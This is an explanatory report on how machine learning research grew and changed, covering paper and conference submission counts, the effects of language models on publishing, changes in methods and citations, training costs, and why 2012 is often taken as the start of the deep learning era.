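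Databases often use software to decide which papers are about AI. Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier, which compares a paper's title and abstract with a map of about 15,000 computer science topics. One part looks for exact matches, another looks for words with similar meanings, and a third removes unlikely topics and adds broader ones. A paper on a specific method can therefore also receive a general label such as "machine learning".

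Stanford HAI reports that machine learning was the largest topic in 2024, with 37%. That is its share of all the labels for the ten main topics. A paper can receive several labels, so the labels add up to 529,000, about twice the number of papers. The share of papers is higher, at 76%, because the classifier gave the machine learning label to 196,000 of the 258,000 AI publications.

The field's boundary also moves as researchers outside it adopt its methods and vocabulary. Fournier-Viger's blog post *Too many machine learning papers?* described database and data mining conferences that had begun to receive many machine learning papers. One conference had told reviewers not to recommend such papers if the reviewers couldn't follow them or thought they wouldn't interest the audience. A keyword search would count these papers as machine learning, but a count of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR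 would miss them.

Some of this growth is relabelling. If a statistician describes a regression method as "machine learning" because the term has become popular, the count rises although the research is the same. A fixed list of keywords can also undercount papers by missing new terms. Sokolov and Kogan found that the share of accepted abstracts mentioning coding agents more than doubled between ICLR in April 2026 and NeurIPS in December, so a list could go out of date within a year.

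### What counts as a submission?

Conference totals also depend on definitions, although they look more exact than keyword counts. Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics* lists 19,809 submissions for ICLR 2026, 284 more than the official number of valid submissions. The organisers rejected 779 of the official 19,525 without full review for breaking the rules, and authors withdrew 5,042. A decision was made on 13,763 papers.

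ICLR submissions grew 68% from 2025, but comparing the 13,763 papers that received a decision with the 11,603 submissions in 2025 would give growth of 19%. The acceptance rate also depends on which count is used. The 5,355 accepted papers were 27% of valid submissions and 39% of papers that received a decision.

An accepted paper can be counted twice if it belongs to two presentation categories. Paper Copilot's 2025 total for ICML, 3,260 papers, is the sum of posters and spotlights, which already include the 108 orals. Its *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* instead adds 2,609 posters, 191 spotlights and 144 orals to get 2,944. The same page has review scores for only 2,610 papers, so that total probably counts the spotlights and orals twice. Accepted papers grew 25% in 2025, the same as submissions, if the 2024 figure is 2,609, but only 11% if it is 2,944.

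Resubmission has a larger effect. Suppose that every conference accepts a fraction *a* of the papers it receives, and that authors resubmit a rejected paper with probability *r*. Each new paper then produces, on average,

1 / (1 − *r*(1 − *a*))

submissions before its authors publish it or give up. At an acceptance rate of 25%, a paper produces 1.6 submissions if authors resubmit half of their rejected papers, and 2.5 if they resubmit 80%. A change in that habit alone would raise submissions by 56% without anyone writing an additional paper. A lower acceptance rate has a similar effect, because it leaves more rejected papers to send elsewhere. ICLR's fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

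### Incomplete years and changing habits

The last year in a dataset is often incomplete. NeurIPS submissions rose 38% from 2024 to 2025 according to the official total, but Paper Copilot's table shows a 65% fall, from 15,671 to 5,526. The table's 2025 row includes almost all the accepted papers but only 251 rejected ones, because the site lists a rejection only when the authors agreed to make it public.

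Databases have a milder form of this problem. Stanford HAI warns that its venue figures for the latest year may lag because many papers appear on arXiv before a journal or conference publishes them. It reports 6.3% growth in 2024, below the average since 2013, but confirming a slowdown would require another year's data.

The growing use of arXiv also distorts paper counts around the supposed start of the deep learning era. Open Data Pages' *Number of AI-related research papers published, from 2000-2024* reports that the number of AI papers on arXiv almost doubled in 2012, which it calls a "sharp inflection".

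NeurIPS received 1,400 submissions in 2011, 1,397 in 2012 and 1,420 in 2013. If the amount of research had almost doubled, submissions to one of the field's main conferences should have risen too. At least part of the jump on arXiv was old work. In the summer of 2012, arXiv received large batches of papers that the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence had published years before, some of them from 2004. Counting by posting date makes these papers look new.

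### How science as a whole has grown

In the early 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that science had grown exponentially for about three centuries. His best-known example was the number of scientific journals founded since 1665, which had increased roughly tenfold every 50 years. That is a doubling every 15 years, or growth of 4.7% a year.

Price concluded from this that if the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, seven of every eight scientists who have ever lived are still working or have only just retired, because the number doubles three times during one career. This would have been as true in 1750 as in 1950, so a scientist in any period could feel that almost all of science was recent.

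When a literature grows steadily, researchers also publish as many papers in each doubling time as in all the years before it. With the 23-month doubling time that Krenn and colleagues found, half of all AI preprints would always be less than two years old, which is another reason steady growth can look like a recent take-off.

Price also expected the exponential growth to end. Science was growing faster than the population, so it would eventually run out of people and money, and its growth would follow an S-curve. AI faces a similar limit within computer science. If AI publications kept growing 8.8% a year and computer science as a whole grew 4.1%, AI's share would rise from 41% to 100% in about 20 years, so one of the two rates has to change before then.

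Later researchers looked for distinct phases in the growth of science. Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz (2015) used segmented regression, which fits a chain of straight lines to the logarithm of a count. Epoch AI fitted the same kind of line to training compute, but segmented regression allows more than one change in slope. The fit determines when each phase begins and ends, and the researchers then look for historical explanations.

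Few databases cover early science well, so Bornmann and Mutz counted references instead of papers. They grouped the works cited in Web of Science publications from 1980 to 2012 by the year each cited work was published, going back to 1650. The count grew by less than 1% a year until the mid-eighteenth century, 2–3% until the period between the world wars, and 8–9% from then to 2010.

Counting references to papers exaggerates recent growth, because scientists cite new work more than old and have forgotten many early papers. When Bornmann and Mutz instead counted the database's own publications from 1980 to 2012, they found growth of only about 3% a year. Their count of references had given a rate almost three times as high.

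In 2021, Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Mutz repeated the analysis with direct counts from four databases. Overall growth was 4.1% a year, or a doubling every 17.3 years, which is close to Price's rate for journals. The number of phases changed with the new data, and models with four or five segments now fitted best. They linked the changes in slope to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

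AI publications in OpenAlex have grown about twice as fast as science as a whole, although the 4.1% rate for science covers a much longer period. Part of the faster growth in AI papers on arXiv comes from the growth of arXiv itself. According to Open Data Pages, its preprints in all fields rose from about 105,000 in 2015 to 244,000 in 2024, or 10% a year. AI papers are a growing share of that total, so the rate for other subjects must be lower.

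### How language models affect the number of papers

Language models can increase the number of papers by making them quicker to write. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues measured the effect in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, December 2025). They analysed about two million preprints posted since 2018 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences).

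The researchers used a statistical detector to find abstracts whose wording resembled a language model's. They treated an author's first such paper as the point when the author started using a model, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using one. The authors counted as users posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over half more on the other two sites.

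These figures may overstate the effect. Authors entering a productive period write more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. They may also start using a language model because they have a lot to write up. The figures could also understate the effect, since the detector misses authors who edit the model's wording or use it only for code and analysis.

Even if the estimate of a one-third increase is accurate, it is too small to explain the latest conference figures. ICML's submissions rose by 104% between 2025 and 2026, but they would have risen by only a third if every author had started using a language model in that time and written a third more papers. However, the study's data end in 2024, and newer models can do much more of the work of producing a paper, so the effect in 2026 may be considerably larger.

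In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe growing concern about a large volume of submissions that don't advance the field, and say that generative AI has made the problem worse. They don't estimate how many of the extra submissions are due to AI.

Some evidence on AI-written text comes from the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 the chairs checked the submissions with Pangram, a tool that detects AI-generated text. According to NeurIPS (2026), they decided to reject 178 papers, or 18.4%, without review, and to request evidence of substantial human involvement for another 123. Heavy use of AI was therefore common in the track, but these counts don't measure how many of the papers would have existed without it. Heavy use may be less common among ordinary research papers, because arguments are easier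 to generate than experiments.

Submissions have also risen in theoretical computer science, where most papers consist of proofs and need no expensive model training. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665, even though the organisers had limited each author to five. Submissions to STOC and ICML roughly doubled within about a year of each other. A boom in machine learning research can't easily explain the rise at STOC, but AI tools that help with proofs and writing could explain both increases. The comparison is only suggestive, because machine learning has also been attracting more researchers and more resubmitted papers.

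### New rules for submissions

The number of reviewers at the conferences hasn't kept up with submissions. From 2025 to 2026, ICLR's submissions grew by 68%, while its number of reviewers grew by 18%. ICLR nearly doubled its area chairs, who oversee the reviews, from 823 to 1,634.

ICML's 2026 rules are meant to discourage authors from submitting too many papers and to make those who submit many share the work. One rule targets what the organisers call "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on the same theme. Authors who submit several papers on related topics have to cite and discuss the others in each one, and give reviewers anonymous copies of them. The organisers can reject papers that break this rule, or even all of their authors' submissions.

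The same penalty applies to low-quality AI-generated papers, collusion between authors and reviewers, and hidden instructions meant to influence an AI reviewer. Senior researchers who put their names on many papers have the most to lose, because an offence in one paper can get all their others rejected, whether or not they knew about it.

Every paper also needs a qualified author nominated as a reviewer, and anyone with four or more submissions has to review or help run the conference. ICML counts an author's papers at the deadline for full submissions and allows individual exemptions. An author who neglects a reviewing duty can have all their own papers rejected.

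NeurIPS (2026) introduced a limit of eight organisers for each of its workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside the main conference, and barred anyone from appearing on more than two proposals. It still received 477 proposals, significantly more than the year before, and accepted 102.

The conferences differ on whether reviewers may use AI. Sokolov and Kogan report that ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it, while ICML assigns each reviewer to a strict or a permissive policy. NeurIPS bans language models in reviewing except in one voluntary experiment. ICML also planned to let authors use an advanced model to get feedback on their drafts, which might improve the papers but could make it easier to submit more of them.

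Rules like these make submission counts harder to interpret. If authors combine three thin papers into one longer one, submissions fall although the amount of research is the same. The number of valid submissions also depends on how strictly the organisers enforce the rules, so a future drop could mean that the rules are working, fewer people are doing research, or both.

### Do the counts show a boundary?

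NeurIPS submissions are the best annual series for measuring growth in the number of machine learning papers, because they go back to 2001 and don't depend on how many papers the organisers have room for. Submissions grew 7% a year from 2001 to 2013 and 31% a year from 2013 to 2020. Growth then slowed to 9% a year until 2023 and rose to 32% a year from 2023 to 2025.

Those dates come from looking at the figures, so they are weak evidence of exact break points. The faster growth after 2013 is too large to be random variation in a slow trend, but it could reflect more researchers, more papers per researcher or more resubmission. The slower growth after 2020 is equally hard to interpret, because researchers may have been sending more of their work to ICLR and ICML instead.

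The other series don't establish whether the growth rate has changed. Krenn and colleagues described AI preprints with a single doubling time, which can't show a change in the rate. Stanford HAI's chart begins in 2013, too late to show whether growth changed in 2012. ICML's submissions doubled in 2026, but it is too early to tell whether a lasting trend has begun.

Paper counts alone therefore support a general claim that interest in machine learning grew much faster from the mid-2010s, but they don't show which year a new period began. They also don't match the change in training compute around 2010. NeurIPS submissions grew 8% a year in the five years before 2010 and only 5% a year in the three years after it.

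## Did research practice change as the field grew?

Research practice changed as machine learning grew. Researchers moved from hand-written rules to learned models around 2000, and from a mixture of methods to deep learning in 2013 or 2014. They began citing more recent work at about the same time, and companies took over the largest training runs. But benchmark contests had begun to narrow the field's goals as early as 1987, and research topics across computer science became more concentrated only from 2017. Growth in training compute probably caused some of these changes. There is weaker evidence that growth in the number of papers did.

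### Which methods researchers wrote about

Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words in every abstract in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, up to November 2018. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" became rarer, while "data", "network" and "performance" became more common. Hao interpreted this as a move from knowledge-based systems, in which people write the rules, to machine learning.

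Neural networks then competed for years with other methods, such as Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on each other, and support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between classes of data. Mentions of neural networks pulled ahead in the early 2010s. Reinforcement learning rose in the last few years of the data, and Hao credits AlphaGo's victory over the world champion in October 2015. (The opponent that month was in fact the European champion, Fan Hui.)

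A single arXiv category is weak evidence for exact dates. Hao noted that the category holds only a fraction of the field's work, and it also includes many of the old conference papers that arXiv added in a batch in 2012.

*Is AI eating software?*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, covers all of arXiv's computer science categories plus stat.ML. Nesta's researchers used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and labelled a paper as deep learning if the model gave more than a 10% probability to a topic about neural networks. They labelled 10,674 of the 116,730 papers as deep learning. The number of deep learning papers grew especially fast from about 2014, and they made up almost 20% of the papers from 2017.

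Deep learning spread very unevenly across categories. Ten categories contained a third of all the papers but 94.5% of the deep learning papers, so about 26% of the papers in those categories were about deep learning, compared with less than 1% in the rest. Computer vision, sound and language adopted it early. Hao's sample missed much of the change because it came from cs.AI, which wasn't among the high-adoption categories.

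The best evidence for when practice changed comes from *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, by the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024). They searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches to AI. They then used the data to estimate how quickly papers on each approach appeared and when that rate shifted. The rate for deep learning began rising rapidly in 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank. Some researchers must have switched before 2013, because conference papers appear months after the research is done.

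Deep learning reached other sciences slightly later. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that the number of papers using deep learning and AI has grown faster than overall output since 2015 in all four broad scientific domains it covers, while the number using linear and logistic regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than output in their disciplines.

A measure of topics across all of computer science gives a different date. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million abstracts and calculated a Gini coefficient of keyword frequency for each year. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. It stayed flat from 1990 until 2017, with no change in 2012, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

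The 2013 and 2017 dates are compatible, because deep learning could replace other kinds of machine learning without much effect on computer science as a whole while machine learning was a modest part of it. In Lu's classification, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. (Stanford HAI put it at 40.9% in 2024 using the same database, so the share depends heavily on the classifier.) The rise in concentration may therefore mean that AI grew faster than other subjects, not that AI researchers worked on fewer topics. Since 2022, the use of language models to write abstracts may also have made their vocabulary more similar.

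The same team also counted new ideas, treating each noun as an idea once at least ten papers had used it in two successive years. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and after the transformer in 2017, and declined after each jump. The ten-paper threshold is easier to reach in a larger field, which could exaggerate the jumps. The latest decline is also uncertain, because the team needs the following year's papers to confirm that a noun has lasted.

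### How benchmarks narrowed the field's goals

Koch and Peterson argue that the field had started to narrow long before deep learning succeeded. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and they trace the narrowing to benchmarking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark as consisting of something to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a way of scoring the predictions, and a public ranking.

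Until the 1980s, AI researchers had no agreed way to settle disputes. Some wanted to imitate human reasoning, while others wanted to build on formal logic or copy the brain. Each group judged its work by its own standards. DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave the leading groups large grants with few conditions. Much of that money disappeared after expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from hand-coded rules, failed to meet expectations.

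In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings their systems had never processed, and the team with the highest accuracy would win the grant. The first contest, in 1987, set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from BBN Technologies. The statistical approach had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering". It won narrowly in 1987 and easily the following year, when five more teams competed.

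Accuracy gradually became the main measure of progress, at the expense of qualities such as simplicity and ease of explanation. Koch and Peterson give the example of learning curves, which plot a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. These curves showed which methods learned well from little data. Papers later replaced them with tables of final accuracy, which omit that information.

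But benchmarks alone can't explain why deep learning took over, because several methods remained competitive for 25 years after the first contest. Koch and Peterson argue that once researchers had graphics processors and very large datasets, neural networks improved with scale more than their rivals did, and the rivals' other strengths didn't count in contests that scored only accuracy. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning also strengthened benchmarking, because researchers found such opaque models hard to assess in any other way.

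The evidence that compute mattered is fairly strong. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000, and graphics processors made training at that size practical. Comparing two networks with nearly the same design is much closer to an experiment than comparing two rising trends, although AlexNet also had far more training data. The argument about benchmarks relies more on interviews and archives, and there is no similar field without benchmarks to compare with machine learning.

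### Which researchers changed direction

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied how individual researchers responded. They tracked 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML between 2003 and 2012, following their papers at the two conferences until 2022. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to score, from 0 to 100, how closely each year's work resembled the author's earlier work.

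Up to 2012, this persistence score had no measurable relation to how often other researchers cited the work. From 2013, a score 10 points higher was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower than expected from the earlier pattern. But persistent researchers published about 0.3 more papers a year for each 10 points.

The citation penalty is small, and the model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. The team chose 2013 in advance as the first year of the new period, so the result suggests that the rewards changed at some point but can't show that they changed in 2013.

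They also report that topics at NeurIPS and ICML came to resemble those at ICLR, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013. This fits the other evidence, but the early ICLR meetings had few abstracts, so their keyword frequencies vary a lot by chance. This makes the early differences between the conferences look larger than they were.

Researchers have also moved into AI from other parts of computer science. Lu and colleagues counted 918,862 moves between AI, systems and theory, and 53.8% of them ended in AI. At most, the other 46.2% were researchers leaving AI, so its net gain was at least 7.6% of all moves. AI gained researchers in every year from 1990 on, so migration doesn't mark a boundary between periods. The team describes the typical movers as mid-career, but in its model, migration peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication, which is late in most careers.

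### Why references got younger

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined the reference lists of about 300,000 arXiv papers from 2013 to 2022. A reference's age is the number of years between the cited paper and the paper that cites it. The average age fell from 12.2 to 6.7 years in four AI categories, but only from 9.9 to 9.7 years in four other computer science categories.

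The first AI figure is probably too high. In 2013 the median reference in cs.AI was 18 years old, and the category had twice as many papers as in 2014. The most likely cause is conference papers that arXiv received long after they were published. If a paper from 1995 carries a 2013 date, its references appear 18 years older than they were when the author cited them. The average for the other three AI categories (vision, language and machine learning) fell from 10.5 years to 6.6.

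Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall to the field's rapid growth, since a growing field always has more recent papers to cite. A simple model can test how much growth explains. Suppose the number of papers grows at a continuous rate *r*, and researchers' interest in a paper fades at a rate *d* as it ages. The number of references of age *a* is then proportional to e<sup>−(*r*+*d*)*a*</sup>, and

average age = 1 / (*r* + *d*)

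NeurIPS submissions grew 7% a year up to 2013, so *r* = 0.068. An average age of 10.5 years then requires *d* = 0.028. From 2013 to 2020, submissions grew 31% a year. The last column of the table shows the model's predictions for this faster growth if interest fades at the same rate as before.

| Year | Average age in the three AI categories | Average age predicted from growth alone |
|---|---|---|
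| 2013 | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |
| 2015 | 8.5 years | 10.1 years |
| 2017 | 7.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 2020 | 6.6 years | 7.0 years |

Growth accounts for most of the fall by 2020 but very little of it by 2015. In those first two years, researchers seem to have turned away from older work much faster than growth alone would explain, as one would expect if they were changing methods. NeurIPS submissions are only a rough proxy for the literature, so this comparison can only indicate the approximate size of the effect.

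The fall was mostly over by 2018. The data begin in 2013, so they can't show when it started. Nguyen and Eger cite a study covering a longer period, in which Singh and colleagues (2023) found that references in language research got older from 1990 to 2014 and then began to get younger.

Highly cited papers also gather citations faster than they used to. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the average time for leading computer vision papers to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. Much of this would happen even if researchers' preferences stayed the same, because there are more papers and each cites more work. According to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), the average NeurIPS reference list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022, or about 5% a year.

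### Do large fields stop changing?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that large fields tend to move on slowly, despite what young references might suggest. They say that when too many papers appear at once, readers and reviewers cope by relating each one to a few famous works, and so many new ideas compete for attention that none becomes widely known.

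They tested this on 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI. One measure was the correlation between the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next, where 1 means an identical order. It was about 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those that published 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely ever to reach the top of the citation rankings. Those that did took less than a year, compared with nine years in a field that published 1,000 papers a year.

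The two findings can both be true, because the average age of references and the turnover of the most-cited papers measure different things. Suppose every paper cites the same 10 standard works from 2017 and 30 papers from the year before. The most-cited papers would never change, yet the average reference would be only 1.5 years old in 2020 and 2.75 in 2025. A fixed set of standard works would eventually make references older. The levelling-off since 2018 may be an early sign of that, but slower growth in the number of papers could also explain it.

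The number of AI papers has also grown too little for Chu and Evans's effect to be easy to detect. Chu and Evans estimate in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a tenfold increase in yearly papers raises the correlation by 0.09. AI publications in OpenAlex grew 2.5-fold between 2013 and 2024, which would raise it by less than 0.04. A new method could easily outweigh such a small effect.

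A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) names deep learning as an exception to the slowdown, because new tools can still spread quickly through a large field if small laboratories can check them themselves. Benchmarks made such checks easy in machine learning, so the benchmark contests that narrowed the field's goals may also have helped it change methods quickly.

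Chu and Evans have better evidence than most that the size of a field itself affects behaviour. The effect remained after they allowed for the calendar year. In electrical engineering, the largest field, they also compared each author's references over time. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's references were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% of papers. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes.

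Lu and colleagues found that the number of computer science papers grew for decades before 2017 while the concentration of topics stayed flat. This is some evidence that growth in the number of papers didn't by itself narrow what researchers worked on.

Overloaded reviewers are part of Chu and Evans's explanation. Lu's team found that, across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. But all the reviews from before 2021 come from ICLR, so the later addition of other conferences may account for some of the fall.

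The team also warns that one response to overload, requiring scientists who submit more papers to review more, could make research narrower. ICML and other conferences now have such a rule. In the team's simulation of 100 scientists, the more strongly the rule tied reviewing to submissions, the more the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the most prolific authors. The team offers this as an illustration of a possible mechanism, not a prediction.

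### Who can train the largest models

Companies now dominate the most expensive research. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook opened its own laboratory in 2013. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. They also cite Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who found that industry researchers consistently produce the best benchmark results.

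Epoch AI's compute estimates suggest that the record for training compute passed from universities to companies in September 2014. That month, VGG16, an image-recognition network from the University of Oxford, used more training compute than any model before it, and Google's Seq2Seq then overtook it. Later record-holders such as GNMT, Megatron-BERT and GPT-3 all came from companies.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (95% range 2.0× to 3.1×). The estimate covers 45 models and adds the cost of electricity to a share of the hardware's price, based on how long the run used the hardware. The cost of renting the same chips grew 2.6× a year, and the cost of buying them outright grew 2.5× a year.

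By the main measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, which is a better guide to what a newcomer without chips would have to spend. Salaries and shares for researchers and engineers also add to the cost, making up 29–49% of total development costs for four models that Cottier's team studied in detail.

Newer estimates suggest that training costs have grown somewhat faster. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5× a year, and its estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025 implies 2.9× a year since GPT-4, if the estimates for the two models count the same things. Estimates for a single model can differ widely. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, while Sevilla and colleagues had cited a figure of $35 million.

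Growth in training compute has directly raised costs, which explains why universities stay behind companies better than it explains how companies got ahead. Companies had already taken the lead by 2017, when the most expensive training run cost only $600,000, if Cottier's figures are right. A large research grant could have covered that, although buying the hardware would have cost far more. Koch and Peterson point to companies' other advantages, including huge collections of data and the money to hire leading academics.

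Cheaper chips have made academic projects much larger in absolute terms, but these projects now use far less compute than the largest models. In 2012, AlexNet's university team set a new standard in image recognition with two graphics chips. A university group using eight Nvidia H100 chips for a month at 40% utilisation would perform about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, some 17,000 times AlexNet's training compute. GPT-6 Astra used over 100,000 times as much compute as that group would.

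A research group with a fixed budget can buy about 1.49× as much compute each year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4–5× a year. The gap between them therefore widens by a factor of about three every year. The group can still study small models, or larger ones that companies release, but it can't check a claim about frontier training by repeating the run.

### Do the dates agree?

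Several changes within machine learning appeared in 2013 or 2014, about when NeurIPS submissions began to grow faster and three to six years after the compute trend lines cross. We would expect such a delay if cheaper and more plentiful computation first made larger networks practical and researchers then switched to them. The order of events doesn't prove this explanation, and the comparison between LeNet and AlexNet is better evidence for it.

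The agreement is also weaker than it looks. Koch and Peterson estimated their date from the data, but Nesta's researchers read theirs off a chart, and the arXiv citation data begin in 2013. Changes in goals, in the wider discipline and in training costs happened at other times, so no single year marks a change in research practice as a whole.

| Change | When it appears | Evidence | Role of growth in compute or papers |
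|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on benchmarks becomes the main measure of progress | gradually from 1987 | Koch and Peterson | not a cause at the start; DARPA wanted measurable results |
| Machine learning replaces hand-written rules | around 2000 | Hao | not tested |
| Deep learning pulls ahead of other methods | 2013 | Koch and Peterson | compute was probably a cause |
| Deep learning spreads through computer science | about 2014 | Nesta | compute was probably a cause |
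| References get younger | by 2014, mostly complete by 2018 | Nguyen and Eger | more papers explain much of the fall, but not its early speed |
| Companies take over the largest training runs | 2014 | Epoch AI's compute estimates | rising costs came later and helped keep companies ahead |
| Reinforcement learning becomes more popular | after 2015 | Hao | not tested |
| Frontier training costs rise | throughout the data, which start in late 2015 | Cottier and colleagues | a direct result of growth in compute |
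| Topics in computer science become more concentrated | 2017 | Lu and colleagues | more papers alone don't explain it |
| The most-cited papers change more slowly | no single date | Chu and Evans | more papers are a likely cause, but the expected effect in AI is small |

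## Why do many accounts start the deep learning era in 2012, and what supports other years?

Many accounts start the deep learning era in 2012 because AlexNet, a deep neural network, won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the next year's entrants used similar networks. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, because large networks, record results and training on graphics processors had all appeared by about then. But few researchers were using these methods in 2010, and general adoption came in 2013 for image classification and later for translation and games.

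### What AlexNet did

ImageNet, published in 2009, is a collection of more than 14 million images in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year on a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, explains that a program could offer five labels for each test image because each image had only one official label, and a picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five labels matches the official one.

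The early winners relied on features that people had designed. The 2010 winner, from the company NEC, summarised small patches of each image with fixed formulas. A support vector machine then learned to sort the summaries into categories.

AlexNet learned its own features from raw pixels. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and it had 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on graphics processors and used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them.

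AlexNet's top-5 error was 16.4%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winning 25.8%.

| Year | Best entry | Top-5 error | Use of deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | none of 11 teams |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | none of 4 teams |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | one of 6 teams |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | the vast majority of entries |
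| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | almost all teams |

The organisers supplied the error rates and the descriptions for 2013 and 2014. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports how many deep learning models teams entered in the first three years. Some accounts, such as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), give AlexNet's error as 15.3%. The Toronto team used extra training images to reach that figure, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the runner-up's error.

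### Why 2012 became the usual starting point

The contest was public, and its results were hard to dispute because, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out, every group trained on the same data and was scored on the same test images. AlexNet also won by an unusually large margin. Its error was 37% lower than the runner-up's, whereas the winning error had fallen by only 9% from 2010 to 2011.

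Graphics processors also made the result affordable to copy, since AlexNet needed only two of them. Earlier that summer, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, had described a nine-layer network with a billion connections. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores, which few groups could afford.

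Other teams followed quickly. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined. Nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat AlexNet's score, including groups from Oxford and Amsterdam that had finished more than ten points behind it in 2012. This is the best evidence for starting the era in 2012, because it shows how researchers responded to the result.

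It is evidence about a small part of the field, though, since only six teams took part in 2012. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of such contests, calls the contest "the catalyst and solid test bed" for deep learning in computer vision, but the contest didn't create the methods that won it.

AlexNet stood out more for its contest result than for its scale. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier network, described by Ranzato and colleagues, used 28% more compute. By June 2012, Toronto researchers had already trained another network on ImageNet with more than half of AlexNet's compute.

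### The case for 2010

In an appendix, Sevilla and colleagues argue that 2010 fits the evidence better than 2012, though they describe the question as "up for reasonable debate". They note that people associate AlexNet with deep learning because it was large, ran on graphics processors and beat traditional methods, but they give earlier examples of each feature.

Their first argument, about size and depth, is that models at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. They cite three. The earliest, a face detector from 2001, combined many simple classifiers and wasn't a deep neural network. Another is the four-layer network with 100 million parameters that Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*.

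The third is the language model that Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Recurrent neural network based language model*. It predicts the next word of a text. The model is large but not deep, because it has only one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and its size comes from its vocabulary. With 60,000 words and 500 hidden units, it needs 60,000 × 500 weights to connect the words to the hidden layer and as many again to connect the hidden layer to the output, for a total of 60 million, the same as AlexNet.

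For depth, Sevilla's team cites Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), who trained networks with two to nine hidden layers in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. AlexNet had seven hidden layers and an output layer. However, a network with five hidden layers was more accurate than the one with nine, misreading 0.35% of the digits rather than 0.44%. It was also the largest of the five they tried, with 12.1 million weights, a fifth as many as AlexNet.

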